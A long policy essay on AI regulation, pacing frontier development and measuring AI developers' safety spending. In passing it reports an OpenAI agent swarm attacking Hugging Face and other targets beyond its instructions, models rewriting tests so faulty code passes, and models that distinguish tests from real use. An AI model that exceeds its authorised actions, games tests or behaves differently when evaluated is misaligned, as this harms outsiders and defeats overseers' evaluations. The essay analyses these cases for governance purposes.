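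Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience is hard to put into practice, and they call the government's record on it "underwhelming". Congress would have to fund it, agencies would have to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies would have to improve their defences. Someone who doubts that the government can test a handful of models well has at least as much reason to doubt that it can manage all of this.

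Opponents of regulation also disagree about whether defenders are keeping up with attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor say automated tools for finding software flaws have tended to favour defenders, who have better access to their own systems. a16z goes further, saying AI creates no net new risk in cybersecurity because it strengthens both attackers and defenders. Gomez thinks attacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving. If he is right, waiting for resilience is more dangerous than the others suggest.

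### Rules that favour large companies

Even a well-informed regulator could impose costs that small companies cannot bear. In his September 2025 testimony, Thierer quoted the saying that "paperwork favors the powerful". Perault writes that a large company can put dozens of lawyers and engineers on a new set of rules. In an interview for Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges*, he said that some companies in a16z's portfolio may not have a general counsel. State laws could multiply the work. *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (Marar, 2026) warns of 50 competing regimes whose burdens add up.

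Higher costs matter to this argument mainly because they could reduce competition. Chilson (2025) told Congress that the AI industry was vibrant and competitive, and that overregulation was the biggest threat to it. With fewer competitors, customers would have less power to punish a careless developer, so a rule meant to improve safety could weaken one of the existing pressures on developers to be safe.

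Gomez uses credit ratings to show how official approval can protect a few firms. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three rating agencies and published no criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. The agencies collected fees from the companies whose bonds they graded, and before the financial crisis they gave top ratings to securities built on risky mortgages. The example raises a problem for any plan, including Anthropic's, in which developers hire their own evaluators. It also supports open criteria and independent funding, which a law could require.

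Some opponents of regulation see concentration itself as a danger. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) takes the risk of misuse seriously but objects to a few private companies deciding who may work at the frontier and which research is allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when many products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. They cite the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many people used it.

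The developers' proposals partly answer this objection by exempting small companies. Anthropic's thresholds would not cover the firm that sells booking assistants, but a start-up hoping to compete with Anthropic would eventually cross them. Perault was objecting to a broader kind of rule, which would apply to developers because of the mathematics used to build their models.

a16z now accepts some federal rules on development. Its roadmap would have developers of the more powerful models disclose basic facts, including who built a model, what it is for and which languages it supports. It also suggests that a government office could test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a biological attack or evading human control. The firm has a financial interest in light rules for start-ups, and Gomez competes with the companies he calls a cartel. Their motives deserve the same suspicion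 as those of the developers who ask for regulation.

### Delay and competition with China

The last argument is that a national law reaches only some of the companies that matter. In its recommendations for the government's AI action plan, a16z said the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had shown how other countries could catch up if America neglected competitiveness. If regulation slowed American industry, China might build the most important systems instead. America would then lose its lead, and regulating a few firms would not have controlled the danger.

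DeepSeek R1 is weak evidence that regulation would help Chinese developers catch up with American ones. The model came out in January 2025, before California, New York or Illinois had a law on frontier developers, so no such law was slowing its American rivals. Its release does show that a lead can be short. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. They argue that governments can partly control the enriched uranium nuclear weapons need, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and hostile states can match frontier capabilities within months. They conclude that restrictions give defenders only a little extra time, which defenders should use well.

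People can accept the China argument and still believe that AI is extremely dangerous. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects their view of AI as just another tool but accepts that their policies may be right. It argues that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that competition will lead countries to neglect safety when they adopt AI. A country that adopts AI carelessly will suffer most of the accidents itself, which gives its government a reason to be careful. They compare AI adoption with nuclear power, which never set off an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. They leave military AI out of the comparison, and a race to develop the most capable models could still happen.

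### Evidence that would count against the view

The claims about markets would look wrong if developers kept their customers and recruits after their models had seriously harmed outsiders. They would also look weaker if rivals copied a safety practice while it was cheap but dropped it once it reduced their sales. There would be less reason to rely on the courts if victims of a model's unintended attack lost because they could not prove carelessness, or won against a developer that could not pay.

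The doubts about regulators would weaken if government testers repeatedly found dangerous abilities that companies had missed, without causing long delays. The worry that regulation protects incumbents would weaken if new companies still reached the frontier under such rules. Testing the concern about China would require checking whether American developers lost ground after the rules took effect, and whether the rules were the reason.

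Near misses would provide the most useful evidence about the rarest and largest harms, so even people who expect little danger have a reason to support the incident reporting that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The facts about models that a16z wants developers to disclose would reveal almost nothing about near misses, although the testing office it proposes might find some of the abilities that lead to them.

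## The case that safety work needs slower capability development

Some critics think developers' safety work would fall short even with a much larger budget, because models improve faster than researchers can learn to control them. Suppose researchers need nine months to understand and correct a fault in one model, but a much stronger model replaces it after six. Hiring more people might shorten the nine months, but part of the work is watching how models behave in ordinary use, which takes time whatever the budget.

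Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safe development depends on three abilities: building each new level of capability safely, judging how risky that level is, and holding capability back when safety requires it. Spending more on safety work helps with the first two but not the third.

Slowing capability development without stopping it has come to be known as pacing. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, report that more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government in the summer of 2026 to support an international effort to make pacing possible. The group has since written several detailed pacing proposals.

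### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about that summer, mostly because AI systems had become better at building their successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could make models more capable faster than developers learn to understand and control them. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets nobody had told them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

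Amodei thinks the pause that people called for in 2023 made little sense then because researchers could not have used the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or engage in significant deception or cheating. Studying them to learn how to align powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Amodei believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

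This is a good reply to anyone who wanted the 2023 pause for the sake of alignment research. It is less convincing about public debate. Amodei claims that pacing would also allow more time for that, but so would a slowdown in 2023.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, so that outsiders can check whether it is keeping a promise to slow down.
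2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The second step is legally awkward because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would not need to make an agreement.

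Amodei's second essay, from November 2026, outlines such a law. Three of its five principles are risk assessment, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks whenever they started training it or using it internally. The other two principles would slow development directly. The first, a speed limit on self-improvement, would make a developer wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The second, pacing the frontier, would regulate the overall rate of progress. Amodei's preferred method is to block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

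Under the speed limit, a developer that finished a model on 1 March could sell access to a firm that makes booking assistants for dentists, provided the model had passed its tests. But it could not use the model to design its successor until the end of April at the earliest. To enforce such a wait, annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that the waiting period start when the developer files a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor. This proposal is stricter than the speed limit because the company could use the model internally only for safety testing until the wait ended.

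Anthropic has begun to slow down a little without a law requiring it. When one of its models advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for capability work. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

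### How much time each measure would buy

The AI Futures Project welcomed the second essay but thinks its measures would gain too little time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the group's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the waits and of Anthropic's training delay. The last row below comes from a related paper, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, in which Lifland's colleagues Dean and Larsen (2026) propose capping the share of compute a developer may use for capability work.

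| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| A 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| A 15% cap on compute for capability work from January 2027 | About a year | An "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement |

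Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model for a later milestone, superintelligence, and found that the 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. All these figures come from one forecasting model with wide uncertainty, so Gould and Bostock's result is not an independent check on Lifland's. Still, none of the waits produces a delay close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

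Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared the September plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the driver should stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he raised the slower speed in the comparison to 85 kilometres an hour.

A cap on compute should slow research more than a waiting period does, because it limits work with old models as well as new ones. It also requires less judgement than blocking dangerous models, since an agency must first decide which models are dangerous. Lifland thinks disputes over such decisions are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is immature. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he trusts the companies' judgement less.

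Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with an imaginary developer:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability work | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Research that does not advance capabilities, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Automated checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capability figures include compute spent answering customers if the developer later trains on the answers. Capability work's share of compute falls by 46 points, of which 32 go to serving customers, 7 to research outside capabilities and 7 to checks for misuse. The plan therefore mainly slows capability development, although safety research gets almost three times its old share. Using most of the freed compute to serve customers should limit the loss of revenue.

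The developer would log every job its chips run and classify it using both AI and human review. Any job that improved capabilities would count as capability work, even if it also improved safety. The company might then publish its totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, for instance by renting chips elsewhere or mislabelling its research. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with further safeguards.

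In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any pacing rule needs such disclosures. A developer could break even a simple waiting period by running the new model on chips that nobody monitors.

Dean and Larsen don't think the year gained from a 15% cap would be enough. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable. Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so it will probably also take an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he thinks American developers should resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

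Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how close researchers are to solving alignment. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and hopes that one or two extra years would help a great deal. Lifland doubts that researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two. Some alignment researchers are more worried about the near term. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

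### A model of where safety compute should come from

A developer that must devote more compute to safety can take that compute from capability work or from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare these options. It covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. In the model, the period lasts 18 months at full speed, with 50% of compute going to capability work, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

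The danger at any moment is the hazard, the monthly rate at which humans might permanently lose control of AI:

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of using a model of a given capability for a month, and k is the danger of each further gain in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. Slower development prolongs exposure to h, but it also lets S grow before stronger models arrive. H is the total hazard over the takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

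At full speed, H is 1.39, which gives a probability of 75%. Gan's best customer-funded plan cuts H by almost half, to 0.71, which lowers the probability to 51%. Gan also tried a more optimistic starting probability of 25%, where H is 0.29. The same proportional cut lowers H to 0.15 and the probability to 14%.

Under this plan, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. If the developer spread the extra safety compute evenly, safety research would get 14.8% of compute throughout, and the 75% would fall only to 58%. The developer does better if it starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and reduces that share to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Safety knowledge gained early provides protection for the rest of the takeoff, and customers lose less at the start, when there is less compute and the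 models are weaker.

This plan leaves capability work at its full 50%, and every milestone arrives on time. So the fall from 75% to 51% is better evidence for spending more on safety than for slowing down. Letting the developer also cut capability work improves the result by less than one percentage point.

Slowing down matters more when society is willing to sacrifice more. If customers give up 69% of their services during the takeoff and safety research takes compute only from them, the chance of catastrophe is 30%. Slowing capability work as well lowers it to 21% if customers can use the freed compute once the takeoff ends, and to about 15% if they cannot. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), found that putting all spare compute into safety research lowers the chance to 8% when safety research is just productive enough to meet the plan's threshold.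 Under that plan, customers would lose 13% of five years' worth of services, and they would have no services for the first two years.

Safety compute can come from customers or from capability work, and which source harms customers less depends on how much they would gain from an earlier end to the takeoff. Taking compute from customers reduces the services they get now. Taking it from capability work delays better models, as well as the point when capability work is finished and its chips are free for other uses. Customers would lose a lot from that delay if they could use all those chips at once, because they would have 95% of the compute after the takeoff. They would lose little if they could use none of the chips and stayed at 45%.

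In Gan's main case, the break-even point is a 63.5% customer share of compute after the takeoff. Above it, taking compute from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability work; below it, the reverse is true. But if capability work uses more than about 64% of compute to begin with, cutting it sacrifices less regardless of how much customers could use later. Gan interprets Anthropic's 2026 accounts as evidence for cutting capability work.

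All these figures rest on assumptions, several of which Gan took from the AI Futures Project:

- The 75% and 25% are judgements about risk, not measurements.
- Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the 75% to 40%.
- Half the safety learning at the full-speed allocation would happen without any dedicated compute, and extra compute brings diminishing returns.
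- Knowledge gained from weaker models works just as well on stronger ones.
- Compute doubles every six months, and the speed of research grows with the square root of the compute it uses. Halving the share for capability work therefore delays the end of the takeoff by only 4.1 months.
- The danger ends with the takeoff.
- The model covers a single regulated developer, and its rivals do not react.

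The assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff matters a great deal. When Gan let the danger continue afterward, a plan with fixed shares and the same cost to customers left a 99% chance of catastrophe. The assumption that knowledge carries over is also generous, since Amodei himself says that researchers could learn little about today's models from those of 2023.

### Lost benefits, rivals abroad and wasted time

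Slower development postpones whatever good AI would do. Amodei knows the harm of delay firsthand, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Some people fear that the delay would be permanent. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, and that a pause would probably cause an "AI winter" after which progress would be hard to restart. The author considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

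Katja Grace (2026) argued earlier the same month, in *Live disagreements with people around me*, that a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time because people would not forget such a valuable technology. The fear of an AI winter also applies more to a pause than to pacing. The developer Dean and Larsen describe would more than double the share of its compute that serves customers, so it could keep earning revenue, although investors betting on much stronger models might still leave.

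Rivals abroad are a more serious difficulty, because they could use the delay to catch up. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped on the same terms. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks America has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more research, compute will increasingly replace researchers, so a country with more compute could speed up again when it needed to. Parrack says this might fail, for example if export controls stopped working and China obtained many more chips.

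Lifland, Halstead and colleagues add that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, who learn from American models' outputs and might steal the models. This helps only while the Chinese developers are behind. Both replies make a slowdown of months look feasible, but neither shows that America could slow down alone for the many years Lifland thinks necessary.

A developer could also limit what it loses by pausing first. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one company stop capability work, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume that work if no rival follows. Replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, Irving argues that companies would not necessarily agree to a conditional pause more readily than to an unconditional one, because a conditional pause depends on the kind of ambiguous evidence that companies seldom act on.

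Finally, developers might waste the time a slowdown gave them. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would involve, and warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if no better one is ready. Lifland calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous". Researchers could also think they had made progress when they had not, because some models can tell a test from real use, a problem the *International AI Safety Report* described.

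In Gan's model, the benefit of moving compute from capability work to safety depends on how productive safety research is. If that research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking compute from capability work would reduce the danger less than taking it from customers. If researchers learned nothing, taking compute from capability work would make catastrophe more likely, because people would live longer with each dangerous model and be no better protected. Gan says that testing the model's predictions would require measuring both how developers use their compute and how much particular safety work reduces the assessed hazard. The audited accounts that Dean and Larsen propose would help only with measuring compute use.

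## How much effort goes into safety and how much would be enough

All sides of this dispute make claims about how much developers do for safety, but few published figures bear on those claims. Anthropic has disclosed how it used its research compute in a single week, and OpenAI has said what one new monitoring system costs to run. Outsiders have counted publications and pieced together accounts. These numbers measure different things, so nobody can rank the companies by comparing them directly.

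### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

About 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic released the estimate that September with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It chose to measure compute partly because outsiders can check it, calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

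The 6% is a share of research compute. It excludes compute used to serve customers and non-computing costs such as salaries. Anthropic warned that the share does not show its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A researcher who spends a month reading a model's written reasoning for signs of deception might use less compute than a large training run uses in a few minutes.

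Anthropic reported its oversight of AI agents separately, and in numbers of actions instead of hours of computing. One automated system checks what agents are about to do, and in August 2026 it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system reviews finished work, flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and passes the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers. The operation is clearly large, but a count of blocked actions can't be converted into a share of compute, and it doesn't show how many of the blocks prevented any harm.

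One week is also a short sample. If safety work uses 6 of 100 units of compute and the company then starts a training run that needs another 50, the safety share drops to 4%, even though the safety researchers are doing the same work. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down, and it plans to let embedded evaluators monitor the numbers. A series of audited figures would be far more informative than the July estimate.

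### OpenAI's overhead of 20%

OpenAI's best-known figure is larger, but it measures the compute added by monitoring only the company's riskiest work. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company began using a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the compute this work uses, so monitoring makes up about a sixth of the total.

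Monitoring's share of all research compute depends on how much work the system covers. If the system covered a quarter of a company's research, 25 of every 100 units of compute would need 5 more for monitoring, and monitoring would take less than 5% of the new total. If it covered all of the research, monitoring would take almost 17%.

Monitoring also differs from safety research. It can catch a model breaking into another company's computers, but developers don't learn from it how to train a model that wouldn't try. A developer could spend heavily on monitoring and do no alignment research, or the reverse. So the two percentages don't show that OpenAI does three times as much for safety as Anthropic. The overhead is also separate from the 20% of its compute that OpenAI promised to alignment research in 2023.

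OpenAI took another step that neither kind of percentage would include. After its models breached Hugging Face and tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk, it paused reinforcement-learning training (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it was preparing to deploy. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Delays like these can cost a company more than a monitoring system does, but measures of effort based on compute leave them out because a training run on hold uses no compute.

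### Papers and staff

Outsiders can compare companies by their publications, without the companies' cooperation. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a Gemini model to estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, then estimated how the share of safety work had changed over time. The share had fallen at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company owed a lot to its work in 2023.

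The samples are small. Anthropic's 86 posts cover five years, or about 17 a year, and the margins of error for the three companies overlapped or nearly overlapped. A short blog post also counts for as much as a project that took ten people a year.

Readers of Finke's repost of the study found more serious problems. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which the count missed, so its true share was higher. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its share. And all three companies do not publish most of their work on making language models more capable, so safety looks like a larger part of their research than it is. Finke said the study accurately measured something with a doubtful connection to the question. That seems right, and the study is better evidence about what research the companies choose to publish than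 about what research they do.

Compute figures leave out the work people do on safety. Counts of safety staff would help measure it, but the leading developers do not seem to publish them regularly. Some company accounts at least show how staff costs compare with compute costs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, broke down the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish detailed accounts before listing their shares in January 2026. MiniMax spent about three times as much on research compute as on staff, and Z.ai about two and a half times as much.

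Suppose a developer spends $300 million on research compute and $100 million on researchers. If safety gets 6% of the compute ($18 million) and 20% of the researchers ($20 million), it receives 9.5% of the research budget, well above the 6% estimated from compute alone.

Headcounts are also becoming less informative. According to IT之家, Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Ten people directing hundreds of AI agents may do more safety work than a hundred people did a year earlier.

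OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear to have published no figure comparable to Anthropic's 6%. Developers withhold even simpler facts, such as how much compute they used to train their leading models (Ritchie 2026, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*). Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and researchers cannot make even a rough estimate for most of the past year's leading models. Ritchie notes that the companies already know these numbers because regulators require them.

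### What counts as safety work

Even a company that wanted to publish everything would have to decide which work to call safety. Suppose a model has been cheating on programming tasks by rewriting the tests so that faulty code passes, and researchers find a way to stop it. The same work, done on the same chips, has made the model more honest and also a better programmer, which customers will pay more for.

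A company's published safety share can depend heavily on whether it counts work that also improves capability. If a company uses 4% of its research compute on work that only improves safety, 6% on work that improves both safety and capability, and 90% on work that only improves capability, it could truthfully report a safety share of either 4% or 10%.

Which rule is better depends on the purpose. Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition for limiting capability work in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather count a harmless project as capability work than miss one that speeds up AI progress, because companies under a limit would have reasons to relabel their research. The simplest definition that meets their requirements would count everything an AI company does as capability work. They reject it because it would prevent a company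 from using its remaining compute on safety and the public from using its models. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap is strict in the same way.

A strict rule of this kind is sensible for a cap, but it would understate how much a company does for safety. A company that wants to look responsible has an incentive to overstate this by counting everything that helps safety even a little. Larsen and Dean suggest that each disclosure describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as not advancing capabilities, so that readers could check whether the classification was reasonable without having to trust the total.

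### A rough figure in dollars

Percentages don't show how large these companies have become. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The Chinese business outlet 钛媒体 puts the figure at $9.9 billion in *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*.

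The following calculation is an illustration, and Anthropic has published no such figure. Suppose that 66% of the money went to research, and that safety received 6% of that:

safety spending = total × research share × safety share = $9.9 billion × 0.66 × 0.06 = $392 million

The 6% comes from one week of that quarter. The 66% is the share Larsen and Dean gave to capability work in their imaginary company, used here as a stand-in for research. Because the formula multiplies its terms, a 10% error in any term produces a 10% error in the result. The table changes one assumption at a time.

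| Assumption | Safety compute in the quarter |
|---|---|
| Research gets 66% and safety gets 6% of that | $392 million |
| Research gets 60% | $356 million |
| Research gets 80% | $475 million |
| Safety gets 4%, under a strict definition | $261 million |
| Safety gets 10%, under a broad definition | $653 million |
| Short-term compute costs double, and safety uses none of it | $293 million |
| Short-term compute costs double, and safety uses nothing else | $586 million |

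The 60% comes from Epoch AI, which used press reports to estimate that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Epoch AI calls its figures for Anthropic "somewhat speculative".

The last two rows matter because Anthropic pays different prices for similar chips. 钛媒体 reports that about $5 billion of the quarter's spending went on short-term compute. The company says in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute from its multi-year deals. The doubling is an assumption, but it shows that the dollar cost of safety work could vary by a factor of two even if its share of the chips stayed the same.

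Under the original assumptions, safety received nearly as much compute in three months as Anthropic paid for in all of 2023. The rest of its research received about $6.1 billion. People who think safety research mostly needs a minimum amount of compute will be reassured by the first figure, but those who think it has to keep up with capability work will care more about the second.

### A fixed share

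The simplest way to define "enough" is to set a percentage. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers, calls on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is far below that, although it covers only compute, while the proposed third covers a wider range of work.

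A fixed share for safety is easy to understand, and an auditor can check it once everyone agrees on the definitions. Its main weakness is that a company can reach it in very different ways. Suppose a developer uses 6 units of compute on safety and 94 on capability work. It could raise safety's share to a third by increasing safety compute to 47 units, or by cutting capability compute to 12 units and leaving safety compute unchanged. The first change would give safety researchers almost eight times as much compute, while the second would slow capability work dramatically without giving them any more. Both changes would meet the requirement, even though supporters of pacing and supporters of more research would want different outcomes.

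Other dangerous industries do not suggest any natural percentage. In *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (2016), DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen estimated that companies spend about $1.4 billion on research for each approved drug, before counting the cost of capital. Trials in people take about $965 million of this, or 69%, but that is not purely safety spending, because the trials also test whether the drug works, which a company must know before it can sell the drug. The figures for AI have the same classification problem, so comparing them with the 69% does not show that 6% is negligible.

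In aviation and nuclear power, much of the spending on safety can't be separated from other spending on the product. An airliner's second engine, for example, adds thrust and also lets the plane land if the other engine fails, so it isn't possible to calculate what fraction of the plane's price goes to safety. Regulators in both industries mostly set requirements for designs, operations and risk, and let companies decide how much to spend on meeting them. If a manufacturer finds a cheaper way to meet the same requirement, its safety spending falls but its passengers are no less safe.

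For the same reason, a low share does not prove that a developer does too little. The share could be low because safety research needs few chips, because much of the work is human labour, or because the company's most costly precautions are delays. It could also be low because managers keep refusing good projects. The percentage can be the same in each case, but the cases differ in how much additional safety work would help.

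### Spending until the next dollar prevents less than a dollar of harm

Economists would say that a developer should keep spending on safety as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, and it should include harm to strangers as well as the developer's own losses.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening this year, so the expected harm is $10 billion. Another $100 million of safety work that lowered the chance to 0.95% would prevent $500 million of expected harm, five times its cost. If the same work lowered the chance only to 0.99%, it would prevent $100 million and break even. A developer could therefore be doing too little with 30% of its budget going to safety, if it refused to fund work like the first example, or enough with 6%, if all the work left to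 fund were worse than the second.

The economist Charles Jones applied this reasoning to a whole society in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, which governments infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. It is about $10 million in the United States. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country produces per person in a year.

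Jones compares the risk from advanced AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output, mostly through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the AI risk over the next decade is at least that high, so a comparable sacrifice could be worthwhile. Jones then builds a formal model and finds that, under most of the assumptions he tries, it is best to spend at least 1% of national output a year on reducing the risk. This holds even if the model counts only the lives of people alive today.

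A simplified version of the condition for the best level of spending shows what drives such results:

share of income to spend = e × r × v

Here r is the yearly risk that remains, v is the value of a life measured in years of income, and e is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a life worth $10 million and an income of about $90,000, v is about 111. Suppose r is 0.1% a year, which adds up to roughly 1% over a decade. If e is 0.1, the best share of income to spend is 0.1 × 0.001 × 111, or about 1.1%. If e is 0.01, the share falls to about 0.1%, and if extra spending does nothing, it falls to zero.

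One percent of American output is more than $300 billion a year. The illustrative $392 million a quarter comes to about $1.6 billion a year, roughly two hundred times less. But this compares one company's safety compute with what an entire country might reasonably spend on every kind of protection, which could include vaccines, computer security and the economic cost of slower AI development. Developers also might not be able to use hundreds of billions of dollars well next year, because the number of experienced safety researchers is limited and later projects would probably achieve less than earlier ones.

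The weak point in this approach is e, because nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe. Some critics put e near zero for the work companies do now. One reader of Finke's repost argued that the world would be slightly safer if the companies had no safety teams at all, because it would then be easier to persuade governments to shut them down. Even a safety share of 50% would not reassure someone who believed this.

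Outsiders can still look for signs that more safety spending would do a lot of good. They could ask which safety projects a company turned down last year and what those projects would have cost. Finke mentions that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. His evidence is second-hand and comes from only a few people. But a list of good projects that lacked compute would be better evidence of whether a company does enough than the overall percentage it devotes to safety.

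### A ceiling on the remaining risk

A regulator could also ignore spending and limit the remaining risk. American guidance for large passenger aircraft says that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft should be extremely improbable, defined as about one in a billion per hour of flight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of about one in 10,000 per year for serious damage to a reactor's core. AI companies took the same approach at Seoul when they promised to stop if they could not keep severe risks below their thresholds.

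A ceiling on risk can require much more than the economists' rule, because it can forbid a release even after the developer has made every worthwhile investment in safety. In Gan's model, a plan that almost halved the hazard still left a 51% chance of catastrophe, far above any ceiling a government is likely to set.

A fixed limit on risk can also require less than weighing costs against benefits would. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, a model's risk is 0.08%, and a $1 million fix would halve that risk. The developer already complies, so it need not make the fix, even though the fix would be well worth the money. American radiation rules combine the two approaches by requiring nuclear plants to keep workers' doses below a fixed limit and to reduce them further wherever that is reasonably achievable.

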